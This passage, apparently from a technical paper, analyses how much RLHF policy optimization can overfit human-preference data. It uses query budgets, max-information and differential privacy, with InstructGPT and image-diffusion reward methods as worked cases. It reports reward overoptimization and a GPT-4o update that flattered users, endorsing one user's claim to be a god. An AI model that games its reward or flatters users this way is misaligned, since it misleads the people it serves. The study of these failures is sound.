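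**Parameters.** A policy-gradient update has one coordinate for each of the policy's 1.3 billion parameters, and each coordinate is an average over prompts and responses. Counting every coordinate of every update gives $6.5\times10^{11}$ queries to the training prompts. This count would be right if the developer wanted all the coordinates to be accurate, after scaling each into a bounded range, but it greatly overstates what the optimizer learns from the reward model. Given the policy and its 512 responses, the reward model affects an update only through the 512 scores, so computing more coordinates from those scores is post-processing.

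The parameter count applies better to the comparisons while the *reward model* is being trained, because each gradient coordinate is then an average over rankings. With 64 prompts per batch, one pass through the data takes about 519 steps, or roughly $3\times10^{12}$ coordinates for a model with 6 billion parameters. However, Ouyang and colleagues made only one pass, so every step used prompts that had not yet influenced the weights, which amounts to splitting the sample between queries. With more than one pass, the reward model quickly overfitted and its validation loss clearly worsened. *Nemotron-Cascade* also got its best results from a single pass.

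Counting the finished reward model as one answer fits the way training worked. Ouyang and colleagues started PPO's value function, the network that predicts future scores, from a copy of the reward model, so their optimizer used the weights as well as the scores. But an answer with 6 billion parameters isn't the answer to a statistical query, so a budget of 332 or 110,000 such queries gives no guarantee about it. The relevant quantity is how much the weights depend on individual comparisons.

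### How many independent samples there are

The size of the dataset, like the number of queries, depends on how it is counted. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. The 33,207 rankings therefore contain between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs before ties are removed.

These pairs are not independent. If a contractor ranks four responses A, B, C, D from best to worst, the pairs A–B, B–C and C–D determine the other three. A contractor who misreads A and puts it last instead of first also reverses three of the six comparisons with a single mistake.

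When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, a single pass overfit the reward model, because each response could appear in up to $K-1$ separate gradient updates. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same update.

A statistical query can treat them in the same way. For a ranking $z$ and a rule $h$ that predicts which of two responses a person will prefer, let

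$$q_h(z) = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf{1}\{h \text{ predicts the order of responses } i \text{ and } j\}.$$

This gives one value between 0 and 1 for each prompt, however many responses the contractor ranked, so the sample size $n$ is 33,207. The budget with noise grows with the square of $n$, so treating every pair as an independent sample would raise it from 110,000 to between 4 million and 143 million. InstructGPT's 256,000 scores would then seem to be well within the budget.

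Even 33,207 may overstate the effective sample size. Customers wrote 26,584 of the prompts, an average of 5.35 per customer, so only about 5,000 customers contributed. The contractors wrote the rest. Prompts from one customer are likely to resemble each other, and about 40 contractors did all the labeling, so their tastes recur throughout the data. For predicting how the model will do with new customers, the effective sample size could be closer to 5,000. At that size the budgets fall to 50 for plain averages, 2,500 with noise and 250,000 with reweighting. The number of scored responses would then slightly exceed the largest budget, while the 500 batch averages would still be within the budget with noise.

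Conversations cause a similar problem. Bai and colleagues collected about four comparisons per conversation, so their 140,000 comparisons came from about 35,000 conversations. Each later prompt in a conversation included the earlier turns. Counting conversations instead of comparisons lowers the budget with noise from 2 million to about 120,000, and half a million scores would then be well over the budget instead of well within it.

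Some of the comparisons also depended on earlier ones. Bai and colleagues used a preference model trained on their first comparisons to select responses for the second set, and their last set came from policies trained on earlier feedback. This gave them more examples of good responses, where the reward model had been least reliable. The query budgets assume independent draws from one fixed population, so adding the three sets into a single $n$ ignores the changes in the population and the dependence between the sets.

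### The comparison for a current run

If all 82,000 preference pairs in *Nemotron-Cascade* are independent, the budgets are 820 queries for plain averages, 670,000 with noise and 67 million with reweighting. The first stage used 819,000 scores, about 1.2 times the budget with noise, which is too close to draw a conclusion. The 800 batch averages fall just within the budget for plain averages. Querying once per parameter of an 8-billion-parameter policy for each batch would take $6.4\times10^{12}$ queries, far more than any of the three budgets. The released reward model again counts as a single answer.

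The results change if only human judgments count. About 46,000 of the pairs came from two public datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The developers generated the other 36,000 or so, partly by having a stronger model answer a slightly altered question, so that its response would be worse than a weaker model's response to the original. The developers' method determines the label in such a pair, so the label is not a sample of anyone's preferences. With $n$ = 46,000, the budget for plain averages is 460, which the 800 batch averages now exceed. The budget with noise falls to 212,000, about a quarter of the number of scores in the first stage.

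As with InstructGPT, the 800 batch averages need a different dataset. They come from querying the reward model on the prompts used to train the policy, which the developers took from a subset of the preference data. Prompts unfamiliar to the reward model often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. The developers' choice kept the policy where the reward model had seen examples, but it means a high average score on these prompts is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones.

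Short runs with large batches compare more favorably with the query budget if it depends on rounds of adaptivity. The curator described earlier needs about $r\ln(k)/\alpha^2$ samples to answer $k$ queries in $r$ rounds. If scores are treated as queries, Rufus-Air's 29 rounds require about 34,000 samples at a tolerance of 0.1, InstructGPT's 500 rounds about 620,000, and the 800 rounds in *Nemotron-Cascade* about 1.1 million. Rufus-Air's run had about 43% as many scores as InstructGPT's but needs about 5% as many samples, because the policy had far fewer chances to react to the scores.

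A much larger preference dataset would put all of these runs within the query budget for added noise. At a tolerance of 0.1, answering a million queries with added noise takes about 100,000 independent samples. *Nemotron-Cascade* tried starting its reward model from WorldPM, which had already been trained on about 15 million preference examples. If those were all independent samples from the right population, the budget would be about 22 billion queries with added noise and 150,000 with plain averages.

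The extra data did not give the developers a better reward model. Starting from WorldPM helped early in training, but the final model scored 94.1% on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better response, while the one started from an ordinary language model scored 95.2%. The WorldPM examples may have come from too different a population. Still, a dataset nearly 200 times as large, which would raise the nominal query budget more than 30,000-fold, need not make the reward model more accurate.

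## What the guarantee covers when the optimizer holds the weights

An optimizer that holds the reward model's weights can compute any score or gradient without querying a curator. This still fits the theory if the curator protects the comparisons used to train the reward model, because the weights are themselves the curator's output. But if the curator protects a separate set of human labels for checking the policy, releasing a model fitted to those labels lets the optimizer bypass the curator.

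### The reward model as a single answer

When the comparisons are the protected data, the curator is the training procedure. It reads the dataset $S$ of $n$ comparisons and releases $R$, all of the reward model's weights. Dwork and colleagues use max-information to measure how much such an answer reveals about the dataset. An answer has max-information of at most $k$ bits if it makes no dataset more than $2^k$ times as probable as it was before. If $S$ is ten coin flips and the answer reveals three of them, every dataset that agrees with the answer becomes eight times as probable, so the max-information is three bits.

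An approximate version allows for rare exceptions. Let $S'$ be a fresh dataset, drawn independently of $R$. Then $R$ has $\beta$-approximate max-information of at most $k$ if, for every set $O$ of pairs of datasets and weights,

$$\Pr[(S,R)\in O] \le 2^k\,\Pr[(S',R)\in O] + \beta.$$

The set $O$ can describe any kind of failure. For example, it could contain every pair in which the weights lead an analyst to a query whose sample average is off by more than $\tau$. This failure is extremely rare on a fresh dataset, and the inequality limits how much more often it happens on the dataset that produced the weights.

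A training run for the policy turns $R$ into a result $A = f(R,U)$, where $U$ stands for everything else that goes into the run, such as the starting policy, the prompts and the random numbers. The post-processing lemma of Dwork and colleagues implies that $A$ reveals no more about $S$ than $R$ does, provided that $U$ is independent of the comparisons. To prove this, fix $U$ at some value $u$ and let $O_u$ be the set of pairs $(s,r)$ for which $(s,f(r,u))$ is in $O$. Then

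$$\Pr[(S,f(R,u))\in O] = \Pr[(S,R)\in O_u] \le 2^k\,\Pr[(S',R)\in O_u]+\beta = 2^k\,\Pr[(S',f(R,u))\in O]+\beta.$$

Averaging over the possible values of $u$ gives the same inequality for $A$.

The proof puts no restriction on $f$, which can score any number of responses and compute a gradient for each. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the number of reward evaluations, only on how much information the weights contain about the comparisons.

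Real pipelines sometimes violate the condition on $U$. *Nemotron-Cascade* took its policy-training prompts from a subset of its preference data, so its optimizer had direct access to part of the dataset. *PrivMedChat* (2026), which describes a medical dialogue system, has the same overlap and therefore adds privacy noise when training both the reward model and the policy. Refitting the reward model partway through training, as Ackermann and colleagues do, also goes beyond post-processing.

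### Counting the bits in the weights

The simplest way to limit what the weights reveal is to count how many different reward models the training procedure could have released. This is the counting argument behind SparseValidate. If $R$ takes up $b$ bits, it has at most $2^b$ possible values, and each value leads the analyst to one query. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, the chance that the analyst's query has a sample average more than $\tau$ from its population average is at most $\beta$ as long as

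$$b \le \frac{2n\tau^2 - \ln(2/\beta)}{\ln 2}.$$

For InstructGPT's 33,207 rankings, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, this allows 953 bits, enough for only 59 parameters at 16 bits each. The reward model has 6 billion parameters, which take up 96 billion bits, about 100 million times the allowance. To cover the whole network, the developers would have needed about 3.3 trillion independent rankings.

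Hiding the weights would have helped, but not enough. With black-box access, the optimizer gets information about the rankings only from the scores it receives, so the number of evaluations matters again. At 16 bits each, 256,000 scores take up 4.1 million bits, and 953 bits would cover only 59 scores. A run would have to score 6 billion responses before the scores took up as much space as the weights.

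The figure of 96 billion bits greatly overstates what the weights could reveal about the annotators' choices, since the weights cannot contain more information about those choices than the choices themselves do. Ignoring ties, a ranking of four responses has 24 possible orders and so holds at most 4.6 bits, which is still far more than the allowance of 0.029 bits per ranking.

A much smaller reward model comes closer to satisfying the bound. Some developers freeze a pretrained language model and fit only a linear layer that turns its internal features into a score. Liu and colleagues list feature counts from 768 for the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3. At 16 bits per weight, the bound requires about 426,000 comparisons for the GPT-2 layer and 6.8 million for the GPT-3 layer. InstructGPT's 33,207 rankings would be enough for the GPT-2 layer only if each weight were stored as a single bit.

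Description length is also a poor guide to how badly a reward model will fail. Gao and colleagues trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the same 90,000 comparisons. The largest takes up a thousand times as many bits as the smallest, yet larger reward models showed less overoptimization.

### The privacy that a guarantee would need

Differential privacy limits what the weights reveal without limiting their length. For independent comparisons and pure differential privacy, meaning δ = 0, Dwork and colleagues show that the $\beta$-approximate max-information is at most

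$$\frac{1}{\ln 2}\left(\frac{\varepsilon^2 n}{2} + \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(2/\beta)}{2}}\right) \text{ bits}.$$

With ε = 0.1 and InstructGPT's 33,207 rankings, this comes to 275 bits, even if the network has billions of parameters. Their simpler rule is to set ε equal to the tolerance $\tau$. At these settings, the information stays low enough for a tolerance of 0.1 until ε reaches about 0.19.

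Developers usually train private neural networks with DP-SGD, which has a small positive δ. It computes a separate gradient for each training example, shrinks any gradient above a fixed length, and adds random noise to their average. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports a maximum gradient length of 0.1 and δ = $10^{-5}$ in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The theorem that Dwork and colleagues use for positive δ allows errors of up to 13ε, so a tolerance of 0.1 requires ε = 0.0077. At δ = $10^{-5}$, it also requires about 460,000 comparisons. The transfer theorem of Bassily and colleagues again requires ε to be of the same order as the tolerance.

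A weaker guarantee, covering only the average error, needs less privacy. Suppose an analyst studies the private weights and then picks a query $q$. Let $s$ be its expected average on the comparisons and $p$ its expected average in the population. The one-query step in the proof of the transfer theorem gives $s \le e^{\varepsilon}p + \delta$. The same reasoning applied to $1-q$ gives $1-p \le e^{\varepsilon}(1-s)+\delta$. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

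$$s - p \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1+2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

For an average error of at most 0.1, ε must be about 0.2 or less.

Published experiments use much larger values. In *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023) trained three sizes of GPT-2, with ε between 1 and 8, to summarize Reddit posts. They made every stage private, using 100,000 posts for supervised training, 179,000 human comparisons for the reward model and 200,000 posts for PPO, with no overlap. A reward model trained without privacy then scored the summaries. The table shows their results beside the bound on the average error, omitting the tiny contribution of δ.

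| ε | Bound on average error | Score, GPT-2 | Score, GPT-2 medium | Score, GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| No privacy | 1 | 1.53 | 1.76 | 1.49 |

A query's average always lies between 0 and 1, so a bound of 0.96 is almost useless. An average error of 0.1 requires an ε of at most 0.2. Even at ε = 1, PPO made all three models worse than they were after supervised training alone. The smallest model's score fell from 0.44 to 0.22. Noise in the reward model may not be the only cause, because Wu and colleagues also added noise to PPO. They suspect that better tuning would improve the results.

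Wu and colleagues also explain why the reward model has to be private even if PPO is. DP-SGD gets much of its privacy from using a small random batch at each step, so most examples don't influence that step. If the reward model is not private, every PPO gradient depends on all 179,000 comparisons, and this part of the privacy analysis fails. If it is private, the post-processing property of differential privacy lets them treat it as if it were public.

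*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) adds noise only to the reward model. Cho and Sun fit a linear layer on frozen features, where each comparison's gradient has a known maximum length, so DP-SGD rarely has to shrink it. They then use the private reward model for best-of-$N$ sampling. Because post-processing preserves differential privacy, the whole procedure has the same privacy guarantee as the reward model, however large $N$ is. In tests with Gemma-2B-IT on Anthropic's preference data, their method beat earlier private methods at every privacy level they tried.

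With more data, a reward model could have strong privacy and still be accurate. The noise needed to hide one of $n$ comparisons in an average is roughly proportional to $1/(n\varepsilon)$. By this rule, a reward model with ε = 0.1 would need about 7 million comparisons to match the accuracy that Wu and colleagues' model reached with 179,000 at ε = 4. Privacy for a single comparison may also be too weak if one person supplied several. InstructGPT had an average of about five rankings based on each customer's prompts, and hiding all of them would require an ε about five times smaller.

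These calculations show that neither description length nor the privacy levels in use can rule out bad overfitting in ordinary reward models, though they do not show that it happens. A developer can measure a reward model's accuracy on new comparisons by testing it on comparisons held out from training.

### When the weights belong to the evaluator

The situation changes if the protected data are a separate set of human labels for checking the policy. Dwork and colleagues require the analyst to access the holdout set only through their algorithm. Suppose a developer fits a second reward model, the evaluator, to the holdout labels and gives its weights to the optimizer. The optimizer can then score every candidate policy with the evaluator before submitting anything to the curator. The curator's noise does not affect these scores, the curator's threshold does not hide small differences between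 them, and scoring does not reduce the curator's overfitting budget.

Max-information can measure how much releasing the weights weakens the guarantee, because the amounts for successive answers about the same dataset add up. With rounded corrections, InstructGPT's validation set could support 500 checks and eight reported disagreements. The curator's answers can then form at most about $(20\times 500)^8 = 10^{32}$ different sequences, which corresponds to 106 bits. Releasing a 6-billion-parameter evaluator fitted to the same rankings could add as many as 96 billion bits, so limiting the curator's answers would no longer provide a useful guarantee.

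The developer could safely release the evaluator's weights by training the evaluator with a small enough ε and treating it as one of the curator's answers. The evaluator would then have to meet the same privacy requirements as any other reward model.

InstructGPT shows how easily a reward model's weights can become part of policy training. PPO makes a choice of words more likely if the response turns out better than the value function predicted, and InstructGPT's value function started as a copy of the reward model. The developers used this copy for policies of every size. They rejected a 175-billion-parameter reward model partly because its training was unstable, which made it a poor starting point for the value function.

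The optimizer therefore had more than black-box access, although it did not use the reward model's gradients to edit responses. The guarantee still holds if the protected data are the comparisons used to train the reward model, since copying the weights is post-processing. But the developers could not have used the same reward model afterward to evaluate the policy independently.

Gao and colleagues gave that 6-billion-parameter network the opposite role, using it in place of human judgment. It labeled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, then scored the policies trained against them. If the optimizer had had access to the network's weights, it could have maximized the network's score directly. The gap between the smaller models' scores and the network's would then no longer have measured the effect of optimizing against only an imperfect copy of the true objective.

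### Averages over the original population

Even for a reward model with ε = 0.1, the guarantee would cover only averages over the population that the training comparisons came from. An average that someone chooses after studying the weights, such as the reward model's accuracy on medical questions, would be nearly the same on the training comparisons as in that population. The guarantee would not cover responses that are rare in the population.

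Suppose the starting policy writes a particular kind of bad response once in 10,000 draws, and the reward model scores it above everything else. Even if the reward model gets every comparison involving such a response wrong, its population accuracy falls by only about 0.02 percentage points, because each comparison contains two responses. That drop is well within a tolerance of ten points, or even one. Yet best-of-$N$ sampling with $N$ = 60,000, the largest value Gao and colleagues tried, would draw at least one such response 99.75% of the time and return one.

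Cho and Sun do prove a bound on how far the final policy falls short of the best one, but it requires assumptions that privacy does not supply. One is that people's true preferences follow a linear function of the frozen features, so that the reward model could be exactly right with enough data. Another, known as coverage, is that no policy under consideration makes any response more than $C$ times as likely as the starting policy $\pi_0$ does. Write $\hat r$ for the reward model's score and $r^*$ for the true one. Coverage then implies

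$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,|\hat r - r^*| \le C\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\,|\hat r - r^*|.$$

For best-of-100, $C$ is at most 100, so an average error of 0.02 points on the starting policy's responses could become 2 points on the selected ones. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 2-point error turns an even choice into an 88% preference.

A KL penalty also limits $C$, but often too weakly to help. Cho and Sun show that if all scores lie between $-B$ and $B$ and the penalty has coefficient $1/\eta$, the best policy makes no response more than $e^{2\eta B}$ times as likely as before. InstructGPT's penalty had a coefficient of 0.02, so $\eta$ was 50. Even if its scores had stayed between −1 and 1, the limit would have been $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$.

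Privacy can also make the policy worse. The noise that hides individual comparisons adds errors to the reward model, and the optimizer can exploit these like any others. In Cho and Sun's bound, privacy adds a term to the ordinary statistical error.

### Overfitting, misspecification and measurement

Whether adaptive data analysis can help against overoptimization depends partly on whether overoptimization is a form of overfitting. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert argues that it is not, and that the fault lies in the metric. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy gets better at earning high scores on both old and new prompts, but the scores stop tracking what users want.

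Gao and colleagues see the two as more closely related. They describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In overfitting, the measure is the score on a finite sample and the real goal is performance on the whole population. But not all overoptimization is overfitting. Gao and colleagues mainly blame the eventual decline in quality on responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. Liu and colleagues treat the problem as misspecification, in which the optimizer makes decisions using a model that differs from people's true preferences.

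These accounts emphasize different parts of the same error. Let $r_\infty$ be the score that the same kind of network would learn from unlimited comparisons, $r_{\text{lab}}$ a score that exactly matches the annotators' choices, and $u$ the response's true quality. For any response,

$$\hat r - u = (\hat r - r_\infty) + (r_\infty - r_{\text{lab}}) + (r_{\text{lab}} - u).$$

A preference for long answers could enter through any of these terms. The sample might by chance contain too many good long answers, which is an estimation error. The network might learn from answers of ordinary length that longer is better and wrongly apply that rule to extremely long ones, which is misspecification. Hurried annotators might prefer long answers they have not read carefully, which is a measurement error. More comparisons of the same kind reduce only the estimation error.

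Experiments by Gao and colleagues show that measurement error is not the only cause of overoptimization. They used a 6-billion-parameter network both to define true quality and to label every comparison, so the labels could not misrepresent quality, but quality still declined. They note that real annotators would add measurement error as a further cause, for instance by choosing responses that only appear to do what was asked.

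There is also evidence of estimation error. Lambert's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers split their preference data in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one model and scored it with both. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model no longer carried over to the second. The two models learned from different samples of the same kind of data, so a flaw common to both cannot explain why their scores diverged. The lecture also lists overfitting by the reward model as one source of overoptimization, which weakens the claim that the metric alone causes it.

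Even with the split-data result, the guarantee still does not cover overoptimization. The two models disagreed about responses from a policy that had changed during training. Reward models with similar accuracy on the original population can still give very different scores to responses that are rare in it. Liu and colleagues describe two ways to address this kind of disagreement, which are averaging several reward models and subtracting a penalty from uncertain scores. Neither would correct an error that all the models share.

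An April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows what a shared error can look like. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the updated model began to agree with almost anything users told it. It enthusiastically endorsed one user's claim to be both a god and a prophet. Lambert recounts that offline benchmarks looked good and users in trials preferred the new version, although some expert testers thought something was off. OpenAI withdrew the update after three days. More ratings of the same kind would only have measured more precisely how much users like to be agreed with.

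## What a reward gradient reveals that a score does not

Two different calculations go by the name of gradient in reward-model training. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO differentiate the *policy* with respect to its own weights and need only scores from the reward model. White-box methods differentiate the *reward model* with respect to its input. For an image $x$ with $d$ pixel values, this input gradient is

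$$\nabla_x r(x) = \left(\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_1},\dots,\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_d}\right).$$

Each coordinate of the reward gradient is the rate at which the score changes as the optimizer alters one pixel value. An optimizer with access to the weights can compute all $d$ coordinates in a single backward pass, using a few times the computation needed for one score.

### Recovering a gradient from scores

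An optimizer without the weights can approximate the input gradient by finite differences. It scores $x$, then scores $d$ altered copies, each with one coordinate increased by a small step $h$. With $e_j$ for a step of size one along coordinate $j$,

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_j} \approx \frac{r(x+h e_j)-r(x)}{h}.$$

Estimating the gradient from scores by forward differences takes $d+1$ evaluations for $d$ coordinates. If the slope along each coordinate changes at a rate of at most $M$, a step of size $h$ gives an error of at most $Mh/2$ per coordinate. Rounding adds up to $2u/h$ if each score is off by up to $u$. The best step size, $2\sqrt{u/M}$, limits the total error to $2\sqrt{Mu}$. With $M = 1$ and scores accurate to one part in ten million, each coordinate is accurate to about 0.0006. If the optimizer receives scores rounded to two decimal places, the error can reach 0.14.

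A color image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values. Estimating one gradient by finite differences therefore takes 786,433 evaluations, about three times as many as InstructGPT's whole training run used.

Score-only optimizers get by with far fewer because they do not measure coordinates one at a time. Suppose the optimizer changes all the coordinates at once by $h\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a vector of independent standard normal draws, and computes

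$$\hat g = \frac{r(x+h\epsilon)-r(x)}{h}\,\epsilon.$$

If $r$ is linear with gradient $g$, the average of $\hat g$ is exactly $g$, but a single draw has a mean squared error of $(d+1)\|g\|^2$. Averaging $N$ draws divides this by $N$, so an estimate with a typical error of 10% takes about $100(d+1)$ draws, which requires a hundred times as many queries as finite differences. Even one draw is useful, though, because its component along the true gradient is proportional to $(g\cdot\epsilon)^2$, which is never negative, so a small step along $\hat g$ never lowers the score. The optimizer can therefore improve its outputs long before it has enough scores to estimate the gradient accurately.

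### A linear reward model

The difference between scores and gradients is easiest to see when the reward model is a linear layer on $d$ frozen features, $r(\phi) = w\cdot\phi + b$. Its gradient with respect to the features is $w$ everywhere, so one gradient reveals all the weights. It doesn't reveal the constant $b$, but $b$ has no effect on any comparison.

Scores reveal the same weights a little more slowly. Suppose a model with two features gives a score of 1 at $(0,0)$, 3 at $(1,0)$ and 0.5 at $(0,1)$. Then $b = 1$ and $w = (2, -0.5)$, and the optimizer can predict that a response with features $(4,2)$ will score 8. With $d$ features, $d+1$ scores are enough if the feature vectors are varied enough and the optimizer can compute them, as it can when the frozen language model is public. For the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 features, that is 769 responses. A run as long as InstructGPT's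 would score over 300 times as many responses.

A deep network has a different gradient at every input, so one gradient describes only how the score changes near one input. But anyone who holds the weights can compute every gradient. Because this is post-processing of the weights, white-box access to a fixed reward model makes the search faster without increasing the amount of data needed.

The answer would be different if a service hid the weights but returned gradients on request. The bit-counting bound for InstructGPT's rankings allowed only 59 scores, so a single gradient with 60 coordinates would exceed it.

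### Gradients computed on protected data

Gradients do use up a query budget when an analyst requests them from the protected comparisons, as happens in fitting a reward model. Coordinate $j$ of the loss gradient at parameters $\theta$ is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\partial \ell(z_i;\theta)}{\partial\theta_j},$$

where $\ell(z_i;\theta)$ is the loss on comparison $z_i$. If these derivatives always lie between $-G$ and $G$, adding $G$ and dividing by $2G$ turns each one into a function between 0 and 1. Each coordinate is then a statistical query, and the whole gradient is $d$ of them.

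*Sampling Without Compromising Accuracy in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) counts each gradient step as $d$ queries, so an analyst who minimizes $k$ losses with $T$ steps each makes $kTd$ queries. For strongly convex losses, which curve upward in every direction, the resulting method needs about $d^{3/2}\sqrt k/\alpha^{5/2}$ samples.

Bassily and colleagues treat a whole minimization as one query, so their bound does not depend on the number of gradient steps. An answer is a vector of $d$ parameters, and it is accurate if its population loss is within $\alpha$ of the minimum. Their bound for $k$ convex losses is about $\sqrt{dk}/\alpha^2$ samples, the same as for $dk$ statistical queries. It assumes that the parameters lie in a ball of radius 1 and that the loss changes no faster than the parameters do. In the proof, the monitor outputs the function that measures how far an answer's loss is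 above the minimum. One data point can change this function only slightly, so the same argument works even though the answer has $d$ coordinates.

With $d$ = 768, $k$ = 1 and $\alpha$ = 0.1, this comes to about 2,800 samples, or 880 if the loss is strongly convex. Counting every coordinate of every step gives 6.7 million. These figures, like the earlier budgets, omit constant and logarithmic factors.

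On the same basis, InstructGPT's rankings would support about 143 adaptive minimizations for a 768-parameter layer. Ackermann and colleagues perform one such minimization each time they refit their reward model, but the theorem does not cover their case because the model is a deep network, whose loss is not convex.

### Good parameters from inaccurate gradients

Minimizing a loss can take little data because the gradients along the way do not all have to be accurate. In *Making Progress Based on False Discoveries*, Livni (2022) asks how much more data it takes to make them accurate. Livni considers an optimizer that uses about $1/\varepsilon^2$ gradients to bring a convex loss within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum.

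| Goal or method | Samples | With $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Find good parameters | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 100 |
| Accurate gradients for gradient descent, lower bound | $1/\varepsilon^{2.5}$ | 320 |
| Accurate gradients for any analyst, lower bound | $1/\varepsilon^3$ | 1,000 |
| Accurate gradients from fresh samples at each step | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | 10,000 |
| Accurate gradients by standard adaptive methods, $d$ = 768 | $\sqrt d/\varepsilon^3$ | 28,000 |

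The lower bound for gradient descent needs extra assumptions, including that the curator's only information about the loss is its values and gradients at the points the optimizer visits.

Stochastic gradient descent achieves the result in the first row by using one fresh example per step. Each gradient is very inaccurate, but it is correct on average because the example had no influence on the current parameters. InstructGPT's single pass through its rankings worked on the same principle, with batches instead of single examples. By contrast, Livni describes a loss for which gradient descent on the full sample goes wrong at the second step with probability one half. The sample gradient then differs from the population gradient by an amount that does not shrink as the sample grows.

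Reusing the sample can also make the final parameters generalize worse. *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Livni, 2024) shows that with common settings, the gap between sample and population loss can reach about $d/m + 1/\sqrt m$ for $d$ parameters and $m$ samples. With 33,207 rankings, that is roughly 0.03 for 768 parameters, but too large to be useful for 6 billion. These worst cases involve losses with sharp corners, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss on frozen features is smooth.

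A developer can therefore fit a good reward model without staying within the query budget for accurate gradients. Exceeding that budget means some gradients might have been misleading, but it doesn't show that the finished model is misleading.

### One long answer or many short ones

Counting a gradient as $d$ queries assumes that the curator answers each coordinate separately. A theorem by Blanc (2023), in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, helps to show what changes if it gives all the coordinates in one answer. Each query draws $w$ random points from the sample of $n$ and returns one of $r$ possible outputs, with no added noise. After $T$ adaptive queries, the mutual information between the sample $S$ and the answers $y_1,\dots,y_T$ satisfies

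$$I(S;\,y_1,\dots,y_T) \le \frac{4}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^T w_t(r_t-1)\right].$$

Mutual information measures how much the answers reveal on average, whereas max-information limits how much they reveal in nearly every case. Each query therefore counts as $w(r-1)$, which rises with the number of points it reads and the number of outputs it can give.

Suppose an analyst wants only the sign of each gradient coordinate. If the curator draws a new random comparison for each coordinate, every query has $w$ = 1 and $r$ = 2, and the total cost is $d$. If it instead draws one comparison and reports all $d$ signs together, the query has $2^d$ possible outputs and costs $2^d-1$. Reporting the signs together therefore raises the cost from 10 to 1,023 for ten coordinates, and from 768 to about $10^{231}$ for 768 coordinates.

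The second figure greatly overstates the difference, since 768 signs can reveal at most 768 bits. That is still far more than the separate answers reveal. With 33,207 rankings, the theorem limits them to about 0.13 bits in total. Separate signs come from different comparisons, and each is only slightly more informative about the sample than about the population. Signs that all come from one comparison can identify it, because someone could match them against a list of candidates.

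Blanc notes that many algorithms, including stochastic gradient descent, already work on random subsamples and so have the guarantee without modification. The guarantee requires answers with few possible values, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a full gradient of InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion coordinates.

For ordinary averages, subsampling works about as well as noise. To answer a statistical query, the curator draws about $1/\alpha^2$ random points, takes a yes-or-no vote from each and reports the fraction of yes votes. The blog post *Adaptive data analysis via subsampling* explains that the total number of votes can grow to around $n^2$ before the error bound loses its value, and a tolerance of $\alpha$ reduces this to about $\alpha^2n^2$. For InstructGPT's rankings at a tolerance of 0.1, that is 11 million votes, or 110,000 coordinates at 100 votes each,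 the same number as with added noise. This is enough for 143 accurate gradients of a 768-parameter layer. Bassily and colleagues' result implies that the same data would support 143 complete minimizations, each of which might take hundreds of gradient steps.

### Backpropagation through image rewards

Input gradients are most useful for image models, because pixel values vary continuously and a small change to an image gives another valid image. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it over a series of steps. A developer who has the reward model's weights can backpropagate the input gradient from the finished image through these steps to the diffusion model's weights.

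Several methods from 2023, including ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp, backpropagate the reward model's gradient into the diffusion model. *Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) describes ReFL as backpropagating at a single denoising step and DRaFT as doing so across several steps at the end. DDPO, also from 2023, treats each denoising step as an action and uses policy gradients, so it needs only the final score. For each 512 by 512 pixel image, DDPO gets one number from the reward model, while the other methods can also get 786,432 partial derivatives, one for each of the three color values in every pixel.

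Backpropagating the reward gradient through many denoising steps uses a lot of memory. *FP4 Explore, BF16 Train* (2026) describes how DRaFT reduces this by cutting the backward pass short. *Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization* also reports instability, because the gradients become noisy as they pass back through the steps.

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show that both families estimate the same quantity, the change to each denoising step that would most increase the expected reward. ReFL and DRaFT estimate it from reward gradients, and DDPO from scores multiplied by the random noise in each step, much like $\hat g$ above. Their errors differ:

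- Gradient estimates vary little but can be badly biased at early, noisy steps. Many methods score a prediction of the finished image there, and the prediction is a blurry average of possible images.
- Score-based estimates have no such bias, but they become very noisy at late steps, where the sampler adds little randomness.

Allocating effort better can matter as much as having access to the weights. Lee and colleagues redesigned a score-only method to do this. It reached 0.97 on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects, at an estimated fifth of the training cost of an earlier method.

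*ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) compares the two methods directly by training fast image generators to imitate slower ones. The reward was the similarity between the fast and slow generators' images, as measured by one or four frozen image encoders. Both methods had the same starting weights, rewards and training budget. The table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones; lower is better.

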